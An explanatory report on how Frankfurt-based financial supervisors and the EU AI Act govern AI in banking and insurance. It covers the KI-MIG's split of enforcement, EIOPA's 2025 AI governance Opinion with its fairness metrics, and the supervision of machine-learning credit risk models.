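# Frankfurt as a hub for supervising AI in finance and insurance

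## The supervisors in Frankfurt and how the EU AI Act divides their work

Several of the authorities that oversee Europe's banks and insurers are based in Frankfurt am Main. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs its banking supervision from the city. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has its offices there, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, has one of its two seats there. Banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide on loans and insurers use it to set premiums, so these authorities have had to work out how to supervise it, mostly with laws that say little or nothing about AI. Since August 2024 the EU has also had a general AI law, the AI Act, with its own duties and enforcers. Much of the difficulty lies in fitting the Act together with the existing system of financial supervision.

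### Who sits in Frankfurt and what each body can do

ECB Banking Supervision has the strongest powers. Since 2014, this arm of the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area and other participating countries. A little over a hundred banks count as "significant institutions", usually because they hold over €30 billion in assets or are very important to their country's economy. The ECB's decisions bind these banks. It can withdraw a bank's licence, order it to hold more capital or refuse to approve its internal model, which is the bank's own risk model for calculating how much capital it must hold. The ECB's mandate is "prudential", meaning that it concerns whether a bank can survive its losses and does not in itself cover unfair treatment of loan applicants.

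EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, has no comparable power over insurers. It writes guidelines and opinions for the national authorities that supervise them, and tries to get those authorities to apply EU law in the same way. A national authority that does not intend to follow an EIOPA guideline has to explain why, but it has no such duty when it departs from an opinion.

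BaFin and the Bundesbank handle the daily supervision of German firms. BaFin operates from Bonn and Frankfurt, according to QA Financial's *Europe’s AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. It supervises insurers, securities firms and the smaller banks, and can give them orders. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, does much of the ongoing monitoring of banks. Its staff analyse the banks' reports, carry out inspections and pass their findings to BaFin, which takes the formal decisions. At significant institutions, staff from both authorities work in joint teams led by the ECB.

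The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the ECB hosts, looks at the financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings, as it did on AI in 2026, and recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to act on them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA's counterpart for banks, has been based in Paris since 2019. Sharing a city gives the Frankfurt bodies no joint powers, and each acts under its own mandate.

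The terms "machine learning" and "generative AI" recur in their work. Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from data, such as records of past loans, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Generative AI is machine learning that produces text, images or computer code, as chatbots do.

Several EU laws cover such software in finance whether or not the AI Act does. The Solvency II directive sets capital and governance rules for insurers, and banks have their own. The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) covers how firms design and sell insurance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for the IT risks of financial firms and for the outside IT providers they depend on.

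### What the AI Act adds for banks and insurers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices outright and attaches its strictest remaining duties to "high-risk" uses. In some other cases it requires only openness, for example when a customer is talking to a chatbot. Annex III of the Act contains the list of high-risk uses, and two entries on it are special to finance:

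- evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, with an exception, which Leaseurope, the federation of European leasing companies, also points out, for systems that detect financial fraud;
- risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance.

The wording does not cover models that rate companies for loans, or the pricing of car, home or liability insurance. Internal models for capital requirements are not high-risk either, under recital 58 of the Act. A system with a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, which credit scoring of individuals nearly always does.

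Duties then depend on a firm's role. The provider, roughly the firm that develops a high-risk system, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and put competent staff in charge of it. Firms that deploy systems for the two financial uses must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it is both provider and deployer.

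None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for the uses in Annex III will now start on 2 December 2027, according to a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

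Each member state names market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act for particular kinds of AI system. Under Article 74(6), the authority for high-risk systems at financial firms is normally the national authority that already supervises the firm, provided the system is directly connected with a financial service. A member state may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination.

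The ECB does not enforce the AI Act, even at the banks it supervises directly. In a formal opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) said it understands that it does not have to apply the Act in its supervision, and that market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking conformity, identifying breaches and enforcing the Act. Under Article 74(7), however, national authorities that enforce the Act at banks within the ECB's supervisory system should report to the ECB without delay any information they find that might be relevant to prudential supervision.

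The Act also includes rules meant to spare financial firms duplicate work. A provider must normally run a quality management system, but a financial firm meets most of that requirement by complying with the governance rules of EU financial law. The exceptions are risk management for the AI system, monitoring after its release and the reporting of serious incidents. A similar rule covers the deployer's duty to monitor the system, and firms may keep the required logs with the records they already hold under financial law. A bank that complies with the governance rules must still meet other requirements, such as showing that its training data are suitable.

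### Germany's split between BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur

Germany named its authorities nearly a year after the EU's deadline of August 2025. It did so in the KI-MIG, the main part of the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which has been in force since 29 July 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications, energy, post and railways, enforces the AI Act wherever the KI-MIG names no other authority.

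BaFin is responsible for AI systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity at the firms it supervises, which fall into 25 categories, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset service providers. The law expressly makes BaFin the market surveillance authority even for the largest German banks, which the ECB supervises. BaFin is not responsible for insurance and investment brokers licensed under trade law, so an insurer's pricing model and the software a broker uses to recommend that insurer's policy can have different enforcers.

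In its new role, BaFin already monitors compliance with the transparency duties and the bans, and it will add the high-risk requirements in December 2027. *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an interview in which Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's department for cyber risks and technology, explained this approach. He stressed that BaFin will not inspect every AI system at every firm. According to Retail Banker International, it will examine a sample of applications and check, among other things, whether firms' customer-facing chatbots meet the transparency rules.

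BaFin can demand documents, inspect premises and examine a system remotely, including through a programming interface. Objections and lawsuits do not suspend its orders, so a bank that disputes an order must generally obey it while the case runs. The KI-MIG contains no such rule for most decisions of the Bundesnetzagentur.

Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the transparency duties. For large firms the higher figure applies, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice. The KI-MIG adds a group of lesser offences with a maximum fine of €50,000. Two of these matter a good deal to customers: failing to assess the effects on fundamental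 rights, and failing to give a person the explanation the Act entitles them to after a decision based on a high-risk system. BaFin can use its other powers against the underlying breach, but a €50,000 fine alone is unlikely to change how a large bank explains its refusals.

#### The quarrel over "direct connection"

The word "direct" drew objections while the bill was before parliament. In its March 2026 comments on the draft, Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the joint body of the German banking associations, supported making BaFin responsible regardless of a system's risk class, because banks could then rely on existing expertise and procedures. But it objected that the draft still divided responsibility, since BaFin would cover only systems with a direct link to regulated business.

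The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, pressed the same point on 27 March. Its arguments and the federal government's reply are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The states asked for the word "direct" to be deleted. They argued that banks use AI in controlling, risk management and personnel as well as in lending, and that with every new system both the bank and the authorities would have to ask whether financial supervisors were responsible for it. They also cited recital 158 of the AI Act, where existing rules on governance and risk management are the reason for giving the job to financial supervisors.

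The government refused to extend BaFin's remit to a bank's personnel department, arguing that BaFin would have to build expertise far from its core task and that software for screening job applicants carries quite different risks from software for assessing borrowers. It also relied on the direct-connection condition in Article 74(6). It expected that whether a case met this condition would usually be obvious, and that authorities would quickly resolve borderline cases.

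The argument about expertise is good, but the argument from Article 74(6) is weaker than it looks. That article sets out what a financial supervisor must normally take on, and it applies only to high-risk systems. The KI-MIG already goes further, because BaFin's remit covers every AI system with a direct link to financial business, whatever its risk class. If Germany could extend the remit in this way, it is not clear why the article should prevent other extensions.

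The government's two examples, credit scoring and recruitment, are also easy cases. The states had asked about the cases in between, and the government gave no specific answer on systems that a bank uses for internal risk management. Simmons & Simmons see a gap in how such cases are handled, because the authorities have a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur but no binding procedure for settling disagreements between them, as data protection law has. Parliament kept the word "direct". The government must review the arrangement within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by the end of January 2028. The high-risk duties will have applied for only about eight weeks by then, so the first review will have little evidence on the area where the split matters most. A second review is due by July 2029.

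### What the ECB asked for in the Digital Omnibus

The ECB had a different concern about divided responsibility, which arose from the shortcut for financial firms. A bank can meet part of the AI Act by complying with banking rules, so the authority enforcing the Act needs to know whether the bank complies with them. At a significant institution, the ECB is the most likely to know, but BaFin or its equivalent in another country enforces the Act. The law mainly provides for these authorities to report to the ECB, rather than the reverse. In its March opinion, issued on its own initiative, the ECB therefore asked for an explicit legal basis for telling them what it learns about how a bank governs its AI systems and manages their risks, where they need the information and under professional secrecy. Without such a basis, the ECB wrote, it was unclear how coordination could work in practice.

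The KI-MIG does not solve this. It lets BaFin staff pass confidential facts to the ECB, and to the Bundesbank where banking supervision requires it. A German law is also poorly suited to governing what an EU institution may disclose.

The second request concerned old-fashioned statistics. Many banks score borrowers with logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will default from a weighted sum:

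ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, and each *b* is a fixed weight that the bank has estimated from past loans. If the weight for a missed payment is 0.7, each additional missed payment roughly doubles any applicant's odds of default, because e^0.7 is about 2. The bank can therefore see exactly why one person scored worse than another, which is not possible with many machine-learning models because of how they combine their inputs.

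For this reason the ECB wanted the law to state that linear and logistic regression, and other generalised linear models, are not high-risk when banks use them for credit scoring. These models lack the "black-box" character that the ECB considers the reason for the Act's stricter duties, and banks already use them under close supervision. The ECB made an exception for regressions that form part of a more complex AI system.

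The point about explainability, the degree to which people can be told why a system produced a given output, is sound but does not settle the matter. Annex III classifies systems by use, not technique, and a refused loan does the same harm whichever formula produced it. A regression that gives weight to a postcode can transparently disadvantage an ethnic group. The ECB also relied on existing prudential scrutiny to justify the exemption, which is in some tension with its explanation, a page earlier in the opinion, that prudential supervisors generally will not or cannot check what the AI Act requires.

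Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. The preamble mentions an ECB opinion, but the first 35 recitals, which cover subjects from staff training to the powers of the Commission's AI Office, address neither request. Recital 4 comes closest, with a general call to avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement. Recitals only explain a law, so the articles may still change either point. But a bank with a regression scorecard will find no exemption in these recitals, and would be unwise to plan for one without a clear basis in the amended Annex III or the Commission's guidelines.

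### Four systems in Germany

For each of four example AI systems, the table lists the main rules, the authority that enforces the AI Act and the authority that supervises the firm under financial law.

| System | Main rules | AI Act authority | Financial supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit scoring at a large bank | AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027; EU banking rules; DORA | BaFin | ECB |
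| Life insurance pricing | AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027; Solvency II; IDD; DORA | BaFin | BaFin |
| Motor insurance pricing | Solvency II; IDD; DORA; from the AI Act, the bans and any transparency duties, but no high-risk duties | BaFin | BaFin |
| Screening of job applicants at a large bank | AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027; employment and data protection law; DORA for IT risk | Bundesnetzagentur | ECB, for IT risk |

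Credit scoring is the most awkward of the four. EU banking law requires a bank that calculates its capital with an internal model to give that model an essential role in approving loans as well. The AI Act treats the credit score as high-risk but not the internal model, although the two may share most of their data and much of their mathematics. The European Central Bank (ECB) examines the internal model and BaFin examines the credit score, probably at different times. The ECB warned that the two supervisors could give a bank conflicting guidance, and conceded that even a good exchange of information would not remove the cause. For example, a bank might drop a variable because BaFin considers it discriminatory, and then have to justify to the ECB a model that predicts defaults less accurately.

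The row on job applicants illustrates the banks' complaint. Under a single EU law, a bank answers to the Bundesnetzagentur for its recruitment software and to BaFin for its lending software, though the same data science team may be responsible for both.

An insurer deals with fewer authorities, but the rules differ more sharply between its AI systems. It may price life and motor policies with the same technique, and BaFin will be responsible for both models, but only the life model will be subject to the high-risk duties. For the motor model, the insurer and BaFin have to derive the requirements for good AI governance from Solvency II, the IDD and DORA. EIOPA's 2025 Opinion covers systems like the motor model and excludes high-risk ones.

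## How EIOPA wants insurers' AI to be governed

EIOPA began studying insurers' pricing software years before the AI Act. In 2019 it published a review of "big data analytics" in motor and health insurance, meaning the analysis of very large datasets, often with machine learning. Of the 222 insurers and intermediaries that took part, 31% already used such tools and another 24% were testing them. In 2021 a group of outside digital ethics experts convened by EIOPA set out principles for governing AI in insurance. In 2023 EIOPA told national supervisors which forms of "differential pricing" it considers a breach of the duty to treat customers fairly. Differential pricing means charging customers different prices for reasons unrelated to risk or cost, such as raising the premium every year for people the insurer expects not to switch.

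EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) repeats the main figures from its digitalisation report of May 2024. Among the insurers that responded, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI, and a further 30% and 39% respectively expected to start within three years. Most of those already using AI relied on fairly simple algorithms that they could explain, and usually kept a person involved.

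Generative AI has since spread quickly. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. They collect an estimated 80% of the EU's gross written premiums, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a digest by the consultancy iason. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of the insurers already use generative AI and another 23% plan to adopt it within three years. But EIOPA (2026) noted when it announced the results that most insurers are still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the 65% is a poor measure of how much insurance business depends on the technology. Internal tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices or medical reports, made up 64% of the uses, and customer-facing tools, such as chatbots, made up 36%. The risk insurers named most often was false outputs ("hallucinations"). They also relied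 heavily on outside providers.

In the same survey, 49% of insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. At least 16% must therefore have been using generative AI without one. This is not necessarily a failing, because EIOPA lets insurers include AI rules in existing policies.

### What the Opinion covers

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published on 6 August 2025, is addressed to national supervisors and describes what they should expect of insurers and of intermediaries such as brokers. It excludes practices banned by the AI Act and systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used to price life and health insurance. It covers most of what insurers do with AI, including motor and home insurance pricing, claims handling and fraud detection.

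EIOPA (2025) said in its announcement that the Opinion sets no new requirements. The Opinion explains how supervisors should interpret laws that were not written with AI in mind. For instance, Article 41 of Solvency II requires an effective system of governance, Article 25 of the IDD requires a process for approving insurance products, and Articles 5 and 6 of DORA require a framework for managing IT risk.

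It can be unclear whether a pricing model counts as AI. EIOPA uses the AI Act's definition and refers to Commission guidelines that treat some uses of established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, as falling outside it. Insurers have long set prices with generalised linear models of this kind. In its consultation response, *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked EIOPA to confirm that such models are not AI. EIOPA then added its reference to the guidelines but left any further clarification to the Commission's AI Office. The association repeated its request in *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025).

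Whether a mathematical model counts as AI makes little difference to a motor insurer. EIOPA points out that insurance law requires proportionate governance of such models either way. The distinction matters far more in life and health insurance, where a model that counts as AI will also be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. In a letter to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission on 13 April 2026, EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, asked for targeted clarifications of how the Act treats insurance. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) endorsed the letter two days later and named the high-risk classification of life and health pricing as a key concern.

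### From impact to safeguards

EIOPA wants insurers to start by assessing what each AI system could do to customers and to the firm. The customer assessment covers the amount and sensitivity of the data, how many people the system affects, whether they are vulnerable, how far the system acts on its own, and whether it could lead to discrimination. It also considers whether the insurance is required by law or needed to take part in economic life. The assessment for the firm covers critical operations, the financial position, legal obligations and reputation. A model that sets premiums for compulsory motor liability cover would rank high on several of these criteria, while a tool that sorts incoming post would usually rank low and need very few safeguards.

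The insurer makes this judgment itself, which is a weak point. In *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation*, Commain argued on behalf of a European federation of savers and policyholders that firms should be required to document a proper assessment before calling a system low-risk. Seemingly trivial internal tools can disrupt services to customers, and a supervisor cannot review an unwritten assessment. The final text instead allows a "relatively simple and streamlined assessment" where the insurer anticipates minimal impact. This saves work on mail-sorting tools, but a supervisor may find little on file if the insurer has misjudged a system.

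After the assessment, the insurer chooses measures in six areas. The table lists the main expectations and the provisions EIOPA bases them on. The two delegated regulations contain the detailed rules for Solvency II and for product governance under the IDD.

| Area | Main expectations | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics | Treat customers fairly throughout a system's life; monitor outcomes; give customers a way to complain | IDD, Art. 17 |
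| Data governance | Use complete, accurate and appropriate data; make reasonable efforts to remove bias | Solvency II, Art. 82; Delegated Regulation 2015/35, Art. 260 |
| Documentation and records | Keep records of data and modelling methods so that others can trace and reproduce the work | Delegated Regulation 2015/35, Art. 258; Delegated Regulation 2017/2358, Art. 9 |
| Transparency and explainability | Explain outcomes in a form that suits the supervisor, auditor or customer | IDD, Art. 20; Delegated Regulation 2015/35, Art. 258 |
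| Human oversight | Define roles, train staff and set up internal controls | Solvency II, Art. 46; Delegated Regulation 2017/2358, Art. 7 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure performance, watch for deterioration, resist attacks and keep fall-back plans | Solvency II, Art. 46; DORA, Arts. 6–12 |

Some of these legal bases are narrower than the expectations EIOPA derives from them. Article 82 of Solvency II, for example, covers the data used to calculate technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. EIOPA applies much the same standard to the training data of any AI system in the Opinion's scope, including a fraud detector unrelated to those provisions. Insurance Europe, the industry federation, raised the general problem in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). It wanted EIOPA to trace each expectation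 to a particular law, and to delete any without such a basis or mark it as a suggestion. The final Opinion cites articles at the start of each area but does not sort the individual expectations in this way.

According to *AI and insurance* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of EIOPA's Feedback Statement, EIOPA also answered that the laws' scope stays the same. But EIOPA reportedly added that even operators outside these laws must apply principles such as fairness and human oversight proportionately, which is hard to reconcile with a document that creates no obligations.

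### Who answers for a system

The insurer's board (the "administrative, management or supervisory body" in the Opinion) is responsible for AI as a whole. Board members need to know how the firm uses AI and what could go wrong. The compliance and audit functions check that the firm obeys the law, and the data protection officer checks its use of personal data. The actuarial function controls the systems in its field, such as those used for technical provisions. An insurer may also appoint an AI officer or set up a committee. It may outsource some oversight work but remains responsible.

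Insurance Europe thought EIOPA had given the board too much to do. It argued that executives should define and communicate a firm's AI policy, while the board's role is generally to oversee them. EIOPA kept the task with the board.

The insurer also remains responsible for AI that it buys. Insurance Europe had argued that a firm cannot keep records of training data it has never seen, and should only have to take reasonable steps to get information from the provider. Commain replied, in effect, that customers have no reason to care who built the software, and that an insurer must not escape liability by outsourcing its development. EIOPA partly accommodated both views in its final Opinion. It expects insurers to obtain adequate information and assurances about a system's capabilities, training data and limits. If a provider's intellectual property prevents this, the insurer should make up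 for the missing information with contract clauses, external audits, its own testing and monitoring, or other safeguards.

A large insurer may be able to negotiate an audit when it buys from a small software firm, but a small insurer that builds a chatbot on a big AI company's general-purpose model has little power to do so. The small insurer can still test the chatbot's answers, which is probably the more useful check.

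### Explaining what a system does

EIOPA expects insurers to ensure that they can "meaningfully" explain the outcomes of their AI systems. They can use a simpler algorithm, or keep the complex one in the background to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. They can also apply explanatory tools to the complex model, and EIOPA names two as examples:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to one customer's data, watches how the complex model's output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates its behaviour around that customer.
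- SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a method from game theory to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the customer's characteristics.

Suppose the average motor premium is €500 and one driver's is €620. SHAP might attribute +€90 to the driver's age, +€50 to the postcode and −€20 to the car, which add up to the €120 difference. The insurer can see from this what moved the price in its model, but not whether the postcode should count at all. If postcode and income are closely related, the split between them can also depend on the calculation's assumptions. EIOPA therefore wants insurers to document the assumptions and limits of such tools.

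The Opinion notes that LIME and SHAP explain individual cases, while supervisors and auditors should receive a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how a system works. An insurer can combine many individual explanations into a broader picture, but it will need more than these tools to show why it chose the model and where the model fails. Customers who ask should receive a much simpler explanation, in plain language, of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

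Some AI systems, particularly those that process images or text, cannot be fully explained. EIOPA lets insurers compensate with stronger human oversight, better data governance or tighter guardrails. The February 2025 draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), already allowed this. The final text adds the condition that no suitable alternative is available, so an insurer should not choose an opaque model when an explainable one would work.

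How well the trade works depends on what the human can check. If a system estimates from a photograph that a dented door will cost €1,800 to repair, an assessor can look at the same photograph and disagree, but a clerk who sees only a premium computed from 80 variables cannot check it this way. Commain proposed a more demanding test for unexplainable models, under which the insurer should remain able to have people process the same data and compare the results, but EIOPA did not adopt it. The actuaries supported a "human in the loop", while Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to accept supervision of the system as a whole, without a person in every decision. The Opinion uses neither formula and does not settle how closely a human must be involved.

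### When measures of fairness conflict

The annex to the Opinion lists five fairness metrics, taken from the 2021 expert group. Two of them are enough to show the difficulty. Demographic parity requires that a favourable outcome, here a discount *D*, go to the same share of each group:

P(*D* | group A) = P(*D* | group B)

Equalised odds takes account of who merits the discount. Low-risk customers must have the same chance of receiving it in both groups, and so must higher-risk customers:

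P(*D* | low risk, A) = P(*D* | low risk, B)

P(*D* | higher risk, A) = P(*D* | higher risk, B)

The other three are calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same probability in every group; "equalised opportunities", a looser version of equalised odds; and individual fairness, which requires similar people to be treated similarly.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers in each of two groups. Low-risk customers make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A low-risk customer costs the insurer €400 a year on average and a higher-risk customer €600, and the insurer charges them those amounts. The table compares this pricing with a scheme that gives the €400 price to half of each group.

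| Customers who get the €400 price | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by risk: low-risk | 600 of 600 | 400 of 400 |
| Pricing by risk: higher-risk | 0 of 400 | 0 of 600 |
| Equal rates: low-risk | 500 of 600 | 400 of 400 |
| Equal rates: higher-risk | 0 of 400 | 100 of 600 |

Pricing by risk meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity, because 60% of group A and 40% of group B get the lower price. Offering the lower price to the same share of each group meets demographic parity but fails equalised odds. 100 low-risk customers in group A then pay €600 for cover that costs €400, and 100 higher-risk customers in group B pay €400 for cover that costs €600. People with the same risk pay different prices, which breaks the actuaries' rule of "equal risk, equal premium".

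Total premiums are €1 million either way, but the second scheme is fragile. If a competitor lures away the 100 overcharged customers with a fair price, the insurer loses €60,000 in premiums but saves only €40,000 in costs, leaving it €20,000 short.

Pricing by risk looks good here partly because the example assumes that the insurer knows everyone's true risk. If its data are poor for group B and it misclassifies 100 of the 400 low-risk customers there, the discount rates are 60% and 30%, and part of that gap is due to error. Demographic parity would reveal the gap but not its cause. Equalised odds would isolate the error, but an insurer never observes who is low-risk. It sees only who made a claim, and a careful driver can have an accident. Insurers also often have no data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics. The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed this out when it asked for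 guidance on indirect tests, but the Opinion does not provide any such test.

EIOPA also addresses proxies, which are permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one. It takes its examples from Commission guidelines on Test-Achats, a court ruling about sex discrimination in insurance. A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men drive more cars with such engines. It may not use a customer's height or weight, because that would indirectly bring sex into the price. A proxy is allowed only if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and using it is appropriate and necessary. A model with hundreds of inputs can contain many proxies that nobody chose, so an insurer may have to look for them before it can apply this test.

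EIOPA acknowledges in the annex that some group metrics can contradict actuarial fairness, and leaves the choice of metric to the insurer. During the consultation, Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to remove the annex's list of metrics because it had no specific link to insurance. Several of the examples are about recruitment or medical diagnosis. The actuaries wanted EIOPA to say which definition of fairness it expected. EIOPA kept the list, added a warning to treat the metrics with caution, and did not name a preferred definition. By October 2025 the Actuarial Association of Europe was calling this approach "proportionate and realistic".

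Letting insurers choose their own metric is defensible, since no single metric suits pricing, fraud detection and chatbots. But an insurer that can choose after seeing the results can nearly always find a metric that it passes. Supervisors could guard against this by asking firms to choose the metric and state their reasons before testing, though EIOPA does not ask for that.

### What the consultation changed

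Industry got most of the detailed changes it wanted. The EIOPA draft described training data as "free of bias", which both insurers and actuaries considered unrealistic. Under the final text, insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove bias. EIOPA also moved LIME and SHAP from the main text to a footnote after the actuaries warned that naming them looked like an endorsement. The actuaries had also asked whether insurers must make their models reproducible or only try to. The final wording is that records should "enable" others to reproduce a model, rather than "ensure" that they can, which suggests insurers only have to try.

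Consumer representatives got less of what they asked for. Commain wanted customers to be told, before buying a product, whether an AI system was behind it, what data the system used and where to read about it. Under the final text, customers should be told that they are interacting with an AI system, but they must ask to find out how one influenced a decision. EIOPA added that an insurer's ordinary complaints procedure will normally be enough for complaints about AI.

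Insurance Europe (2025) warned that supervisors might treat the Opinion's language as binding, and its full response singled out the frequent use of "should". EIOPA did not concede this point. It replied that the word is usual in its guidance and implies no obligation, as DLA Piper reports. That is legally correct, but an insurer whose supervisor cites the Opinion during an inspection will rarely find it worthwhile to argue that it is only advice.

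### Will 27 countries apply it alike?

The more serious problem is that supervisors may interpret the same flexible text differently. EIOPA recognised this risk in its impact assessment, which compared high-level guidance with detailed rules for particular uses. EIOPA expected detailed rules to guarantee equal conditions wherever they applied, but to cost insurers more and take longer to write. It chose high-level guidance and listed as a benefit that supervisors could adapt their work to their own markets. But this freedom to adapt conflicts with another aim of the Opinion, which is to make supervision more consistent across the EU.

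EIOPA's text leaves room for supervisors in two countries to treat motor insurers with the same bought-in pricing model differently. One supervisor might consider the impact high because the cover is compulsory, and demand tests for indirect discrimination and an external audit. The other might accept a short assessment and the provider's assurances because the insurer is small. After the actuaries asked whether proportionality should follow the insurer's size or the harm its AI might cause, EIOPA tied it more closely to a system's impact on customers and the firm. But it gives no thresholds, and Article 41 of Solvency II still refers to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the insurer's operations.

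Insurance Europe also warned that an insurer will answer to one authority for high-risk AI systems and another for the rest if its country assigns enforcement of the AI Act to a body other than the insurance supervisor. Germany has avoided this for insurers by giving both jobs to BaFin.

The Opinion is weak, but it helps supervisors by giving them a common vocabulary and set of questions. Without it, each would have had to work out alone how three EU laws apply to a chatbot. The Actuarial Association of Europe welcomed it for reducing uncertainty, and an insurer active in several countries can at least prepare one set of documents for all of them.

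EIOPA's main response to the risk of divergence is to review national supervisors' practices two years after the opinion's publication, from August 2027. It has not said how it will measure convergence or what it will do if it finds little. It also promised more detailed analysis of specific systems, and further guidance where appropriate. So far in 2026, it has published the generative AI survey, written its letter on the AI Act and joined the EU's banking and securities authorities in a statement on IT risks from frontier AI models, which EIOPA (2026) announced on 31 July. None of these covers how a supervisor should judge a motor pricing model. If the review finds wide differences, EIOPA could turn the most important expectations into guidelines, which carry more weight with national authorities than an opinion.

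## How the ECB, the Bundesbank and BaFin supervise banks' models and AI systems

Supervisors have the most say over a bank's AI when the bank wants to use it in an internal model. A bank can launch a chatbot or a fraud detector without its supervisor's approval, but it needs permission to calculate its required capital with its own model. The ECB decides for significant institutions and BaFin for smaller German banks. A bank without permission has to use the standard percentages in EU law, which usually require more capital.

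### Expected loss and required capital

For loans, the central figure in an internal model is the probability of default. This is the chance that, within a year, a borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments or become unlikely to pay. The bank combines it with the loss given default, which is the share of the debt it would lose, and the exposure, which is the amount owed at that point:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

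A €10,000 consumer loan with a 2% probability of default and a 45% loss given default has an expected loss of 2% × 45% × €10,000 = €90. If the bank retrains its model on newer data and the probability falls to 1.5%, the expected loss falls to €67.50, although the borrower and the loan are the same.

Required capital, which is meant to cover losses beyond the expected ones, also falls, though less steeply. Under the EU's formula for ordinary consumer loans, the minimum for this loan drops from about €464 to about €427, before any extra buffers. On €10 billion of such loans, the bank could hold about €37 million less capital. But if the new estimate reflects a few good years rather than a lasting improvement, the bank will be short of capital when bad years come. Supervisors therefore want to know how a model learns and how often it changes.

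### What BaFin and the Bundesbank asked the industry

In July 2021 BaFin and the Bundesbank put 17 questions to banks and insurers in *Machine learning in risk models*. The paper covered models for required capital and models that firms can use in their own risk management without needing approval.

The two authorities declined to define machine learning. They proposed to inspect a model more closely the more complex it is, the more data it uses, the more often it adapts and the more the firm relies on its output. They placed a logistic regression with a few variables at the low end of this scale and a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of calculations with very many adjustable weights, near the high end. The neural network might also take in unstructured data such as text.

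BaFin and the Bundesbank's *Machine learning in risk models* (2022) summarises the responses to their consultation. Firms liked the supervisors' approach and reported hardly any machine learning in their capital models. Some used it for "challenger" models, which they ran alongside a traditional model to check its results.

The authorities accepted that better predictions could justify a "black box", but wanted the modeller to show that the gain was worth the loss of explainability. They worried about overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data that do not hold for new borrowers. They considered explanatory tools of the kind EIOPA mentions, such as LIME and SHAP, promising, but warned that these tools are also models with their own assumptions and weaknesses.

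The firms disagreed about whether such tools solved the black-box problem. One respondent compared a machine-learning model to a complicated clock, in which anyone can see which cogs touch but nobody can readily follow the whole mechanism. Most firms felt that a bank should have to explain only the final output, not every step of the calculation.

It was harder to decide whether retraining counts as a change to a model or as maintenance. A bank must tell its supervisor about changes to an approved model and wait for approval of the important ones, but it can carry out routine maintenance freely. A traditional model usually keeps its structure when a bank updates it with new data. Retraining a neural network can alter even the number of layers, so nearly the same data can produce a very different model. A series of small updates can also make a model very different from the approved version,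 even if no single update looks like a change.

Many firms replied that retraining should not count as a model change. One suggested that supervisors should assess the whole learning process and count only alterations to that process as changes. This would let a bank react to new data without waiting for approval. But the supervisor would then be approving a process for making models rather than any particular model, and the drop from €90 to €67.50 could occur even if nobody had altered that process.

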